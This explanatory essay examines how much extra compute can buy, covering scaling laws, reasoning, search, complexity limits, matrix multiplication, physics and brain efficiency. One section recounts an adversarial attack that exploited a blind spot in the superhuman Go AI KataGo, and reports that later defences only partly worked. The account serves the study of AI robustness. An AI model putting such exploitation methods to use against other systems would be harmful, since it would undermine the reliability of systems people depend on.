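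Other tasks are useful only once they are finished. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, after an effort that began on 1 September. With a thousandth of the hardware, the same amount of computation might have taken 19 years.

### Returns to training, reasoning and search

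AI developers have measured some of these curves. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell in proportion to *C*^−0.05. A thousandfold increase in training compute therefore cuts the loss by 29%. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor,

loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28,

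where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.58. Multiplying the compute by 1,000, split evenly between weights and data, lowers it to 2.00. Another thousandfold increase lowers it to 1.80 and a third to 1.73. The last two figures are far beyond the data behind the formula, and other researchers who refitted it got different constants, but each increase would buy less than the one before.

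The same work showed that compute can be used inefficiently. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the company's older Gopher, with 280 billion, using a similar amount of compute, because it learned from over four times as much text. Genewein and colleagues add that simple scaling laws sometimes fail, and that a law for loss or benchmark scores doesn't establish how quickly useful abilities will grow.

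A small improvement in a model's accuracy, one that hardly shows on a test of single steps, can more than double the number of long jobs it does correctly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 90% of the time.

Developers can also use more compute while a model is answering. An early version of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. That is about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also from 2025, scored 71.0% on a mathematics competition when it answered each problem once, and 86.7% when researchers took the most common of 64 answers, a gain of about 2.6 points per doubling. Neither model could keep improving at that rate for long, because the maximum score is 100%.

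More reasoning can even make answers worse. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant information to the question. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned. In Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 test of questions that people find simple, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning for longer presumably doesn't help it see the picture more accurately.

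In chess, the return on extra compute depends heavily on the software. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every continuation would need about 35 times as much compute to look one half-move (a move by one side) further ahead. With 1,000 times the compute, it would look fewer than two half-moves further. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, reduces the factor of 35 to about 6 at best, so the same increase adds almost four half-moves. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, found in the early 1980s that each extra half-move added about 200 points to its rating, though less at greater depths. At 200 points per half-move, 1,000 times the compute would add about 780 points, or 78 per doubling. Today's engines gain much less from extra compute, because two very strong engines usually draw.

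### Problems that outgrow the computer

For some problems, the work doubles each time the problem grows by one unit. One example is satisfiability, where somebody has to set *n* switches so that they obey a list of rules. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so a machine with 1,000 times the compute can handle only

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

more switches in the same time. Even a 2.9-million-fold advantage adds only 21, and Grover's search on a quantum computer would at best double these gains.

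Computer scientists long suspected that no method could do much better in the worst case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that the time for rules involving three switches each must grow exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the time that the new methods take as

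2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where the O allows for an unknown constant. This grows more slowly than any exponential, but only just. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new method would need more than 65,536 switches to beat trying every setting, leaving aside very small problems. It would need about 2⁵⁶⁰ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to beat the best earlier methods, whose time grows as 1.307ⁿ.

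Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had doubted the hypothesis for years, told the news agency AFP that the result could allow much more efficient computing in many situations (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the result's practical effect as very limited for now.

An older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, has not been disproved. It says that no method can reduce the exponent from *n* to a smaller power of *n*, such as √*n*. Such a reduction would be a much bigger change. If a method took 2^√*n* steps, a machine that could handle 10,000 switches would be able to handle about 2,100 more with 1,000 times the computing power, compared with 10 more using brute force. Some related problems already have methods this fast, such as finding a round trip through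 every town on a map whose roads never cross. Brunner and colleagues show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method for that problem can be much faster.

These limits apply to the hardest cases. Many practical problems have patterns that good software can exploit, and a delivery company needs only a short route, which may be much easier to find than the shortest one. An enhanced human can run the same software on a rented computer, so a shortcut can help both enhanced humans and AI systems.

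### An exact limit for multiplying matrices

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices require eight multiplications, and discovered that seven are enough. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and decades of further work have lowered it to 2.37.

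In October 2026, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that the proof gave no matrix size at which the method would be competitive, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm. In November, OpenAI released its model's proof that no exact method can have a lower exponent. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent must be above 2.

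According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4) / 2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress many networks that check lists for repeated items. The result would be smaller than such networks can be, so no faster method exists. The version of the proof checked by the program Lean covers only methods that don't use division.

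Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications, compared with a trillion by the textbook method, so better algorithms could never reduce the number of multiplications at that size by more than a factor of 2,000. With 1,000 times the compute, the best possible exponent would let someone multiply matrices about 22 times as wide, compared with 10 times as wide by the textbook method. AI developers can get around the limit by accepting approximate products or designing models that need fewer matrix multiplications.

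Checking a matrix product can take much less computation than calculating it. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C* for *n* × *n* matrices, one can choose a random list of zeros and ones, *x*, and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so 20 rounds miss an error less than once in a million. For *n* = 10,000, all 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, over 160 times fewer than the textbook method of calculating the product. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) proves that the computation needed for an exact check without randomness grows with the same exponent of *n* as the multiplication itself. A person with modest hardware can therefore check some of an AI's work if a tiny risk of error is acceptable.

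### Questions without a general method

Some problems have no general solution at any speed. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applies the first to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

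More compute and better ideas can still settle individual cases. In 2024 an online group proved that a certain very simple kind of program, with five internal states, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. Nobody knows the limit for six states. An AI may well get further than people on such questions, but it can't turn those successes into a method that always works.

### Missing information and slow experiments

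A thinker may also lack the facts. Suppose 100 people take a new drug that causes liver damage in one patient in 1,000. There is a 90% chance that none of them is harmed, and in that case no analysis of the trial, however long, will reveal the danger. Testing 3,000 people would produce at least one case 95% of the time.

Chaotic systems such as the weather make information go out of date. A tiny error in today's measurements grows roughly as

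error(*t*) = error(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *d* is the time it takes to double. If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend a forecast by 20 days. That is already a logarithmic return, and it requires better instruments as well as more computers. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real limit is stricter, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster than errors in large storms. Day-to-day forecasts might then have a ceiling of a few weeks, however good the measurements are.

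Experiments on people, economies and ecosystems also take time. If a cancer trial needs five years of follow-up and one year of analysis and planning, a mind 1,000 times as fast reduces the total from six years to five years and nine hours. Genewein and colleagues note that a simulation can replace an experiment only if the simulation is precise enough. An AI could still save years by choosing an effective drug for the first trial, if existing data are good enough to identify one.

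### Limits from physics

Four physical limits apply to brains and machines alike. The table compares them with present hardware, using earlier figures for Rubin chips and synapses.

| Limit | Formula | What it allows | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | *kT* ln 2 | At least 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature | A Rubin chip uses about 50 million times as much per 8-bit operation |
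| Speed of light | *c* | A round trip across an Earth-sized computer in 85 milliseconds | A Rubin chip does 1.5×10¹⁵ operations in that time |
| Bremermann's limit | *mc*²/*h* | 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | A Rubin chip does 1.75×10¹⁶ operations a second |
| Bekenstein bound | 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | 2.6×10⁴² bits in an object with the size and mass of a brain | The brain's synapses might store 4×10¹⁴ to 1.2×10¹⁶ bits |

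In Landauer's formula, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Bremermann's limit comes from quantum physics, which restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. The Bekenstein bound comes from black hole physics and gives the most information that a sphere of radius *R* and energy *E* can hold.

The last two limits are so high that they barely constrain any machine likely to exist. Even if chips improved by a factor of 1.5 every year, they would need almost two centuries to reach Bremermann's limit, and heat would stop them long before then. The speed of light becomes a constraint sooner. A planet-sized computer could do an enormous amount of work, but a signal could make the round trip between its opposite sides only about 12 times a second, so it might behave more like a society than a single mind.

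Computers are also closer to Landauer's limit than they appear, because one arithmetic operation can erase many bits. In theory, reversible computers could avoid most of the energy use this limit requires by erasing almost nothing, but nobody has built a practical one.

### How efficient is the brain?

If evolution has already brought the brain close to these limits, engineers have little room to improve on its use of energy. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* argues that it has, and estimates that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best an ordinary, irreversible computer could do at the same temperature.

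With 20 watts and 10¹⁴ signals a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, the brain uses 2×10⁻¹³ joules per signal. That is some 70 million times Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit. Cannell argues that a synapse does much more than erase one bit, because it handles a graded signal in the presence of random noise. If *N* charged particles carry the signal, their number typically varies by about √*N*, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. This would reduce the gap to a factor of about 1,000. Cannell attributes much of the remaining energy to wiring, since sending a signal along an ordinary wire or nerve takes roughly Landauer's minimum again for every nanometre it travels.

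Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a single nerve signal involves thousands of molecules and ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and that a process this wasteful can't be near the limit. Cannell's point about noise partly answers this, but how much it explains depends heavily on how many levels of strength a synapse has. If synapses have only the 26 distinguishable strengths found in the rat hippocampus, about 700 particles would be enough, and most of the gap would remain unexplained.

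Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, disputed the argument about wiring because existing cables already use less energy than Cannell's model allows. For example, an optical link that uses 10 picojoules to send a bit through 10 kilometres of fibre spends 10⁻²⁴ joules per nanometre, nearly 3,000 times less than Landauer's minimum. Cannell could reply that optical parts are far too bulky to connect 10¹⁴ synapses inside a skull. That is a good defence of the brain, but bulk is less of an obstacle for a data centre, which has more room.

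Suppose chips are seven times less efficient than the brain, as Carlsmith's middle estimate implies. If the brain is ten times short of the limit, chip makers can still improve efficiency by a factor of 70, which would take about ten years if it grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. If the brain is a million times short, they can improve it by a factor of 7 million, which would take 39 years at the same rate. Cannell's view therefore implies a much earlier end to growth in machine intelligence from more efficient chips. That earlier end would not remove the existing resource gap, because Colossus 2 already draws as much power as 62 million brains.

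### When the stronger side gets it wrong

An AI with superhuman ability on average can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. Their program used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won over 97% of its games against a version with superhuman strength, yet amateurs could beat their program. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. Giving KataGo much more time to search made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it.

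Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. He beat a far better-resourced opponent, though a computer had found the weakness he exploited.

Later defences for Go programs helped only partly. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. The defended programs resisted the original attack much better, but newly trained attackers still beat them in roughly 80 to 90% of games. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so if developers can't remove such weaknesses there, AI systems that handle messier tasks are likely to have them too.

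Humanity's First Exam tests for weaknesses that appear without an attacker. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They built each question into a family of four similar ones. The five best models solved every family on at least one try, so they had the necessary ability but didn't use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

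Extra compute can correct some of these errors. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, taking the majority of three answers raises its accuracy to 99.7%. Voting doesn't help if the model misreads a picture the same way each time, and pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam consists of questions that models had found difficult, so it exaggerates how often they fail at everyday tasks.

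People make simple mistakes with pictures too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments, some of which require imagining that an object has moved. On questions such as which object is closer to another, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, the figures were 71.3% and 85.6%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement.

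### Small leads in contests

A logarithmic advantage sounds harmless, but in a contest it can be decisive. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. If 1,000 times the compute adds 780 points, as Belle's results suggest, the odds are about 90 to 1 and the richer side scores almost 99%. In general, when ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, the odds rise as a power of the compute ratio:

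odds = (*C*₁ / *C*₂)^0.65.

With twice the compute, a player would score 61%, and with 10% more, 51.5%.

Repetition magnifies small leads. A player who wins 55% of single games has an 84% chance of winning a majority of 101 games, and a chance of over 99.9% with 1,001. In other contests, the winner takes everything. A trader who reacts a millisecond late may miss the bargain, and the second company to invent a drug may not get the patent.

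A capability gap matters only where one side's success comes at the other's expense, so how much people should worry about it depends partly on how much of life is competitive. If an AI finds a cure for malaria a year before an enhanced human would have, patients are better off and the human can work on something else. But a one-year lead in developing a weapon could decide a war.

A ceiling on performance can protect the weaker side even in a contest. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, so a laptop with a perfect strategy will never lose to a data centre. Problems whose difficulty grows exponentially can protect people too. Adding ten bits to an encryption key takes almost no extra computation and cancels a 1,000-fold advantage in guessing keys. This protection lasts only until someone finds a better attack than guessing, and the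 side with more compute can put more of it into looking for one.
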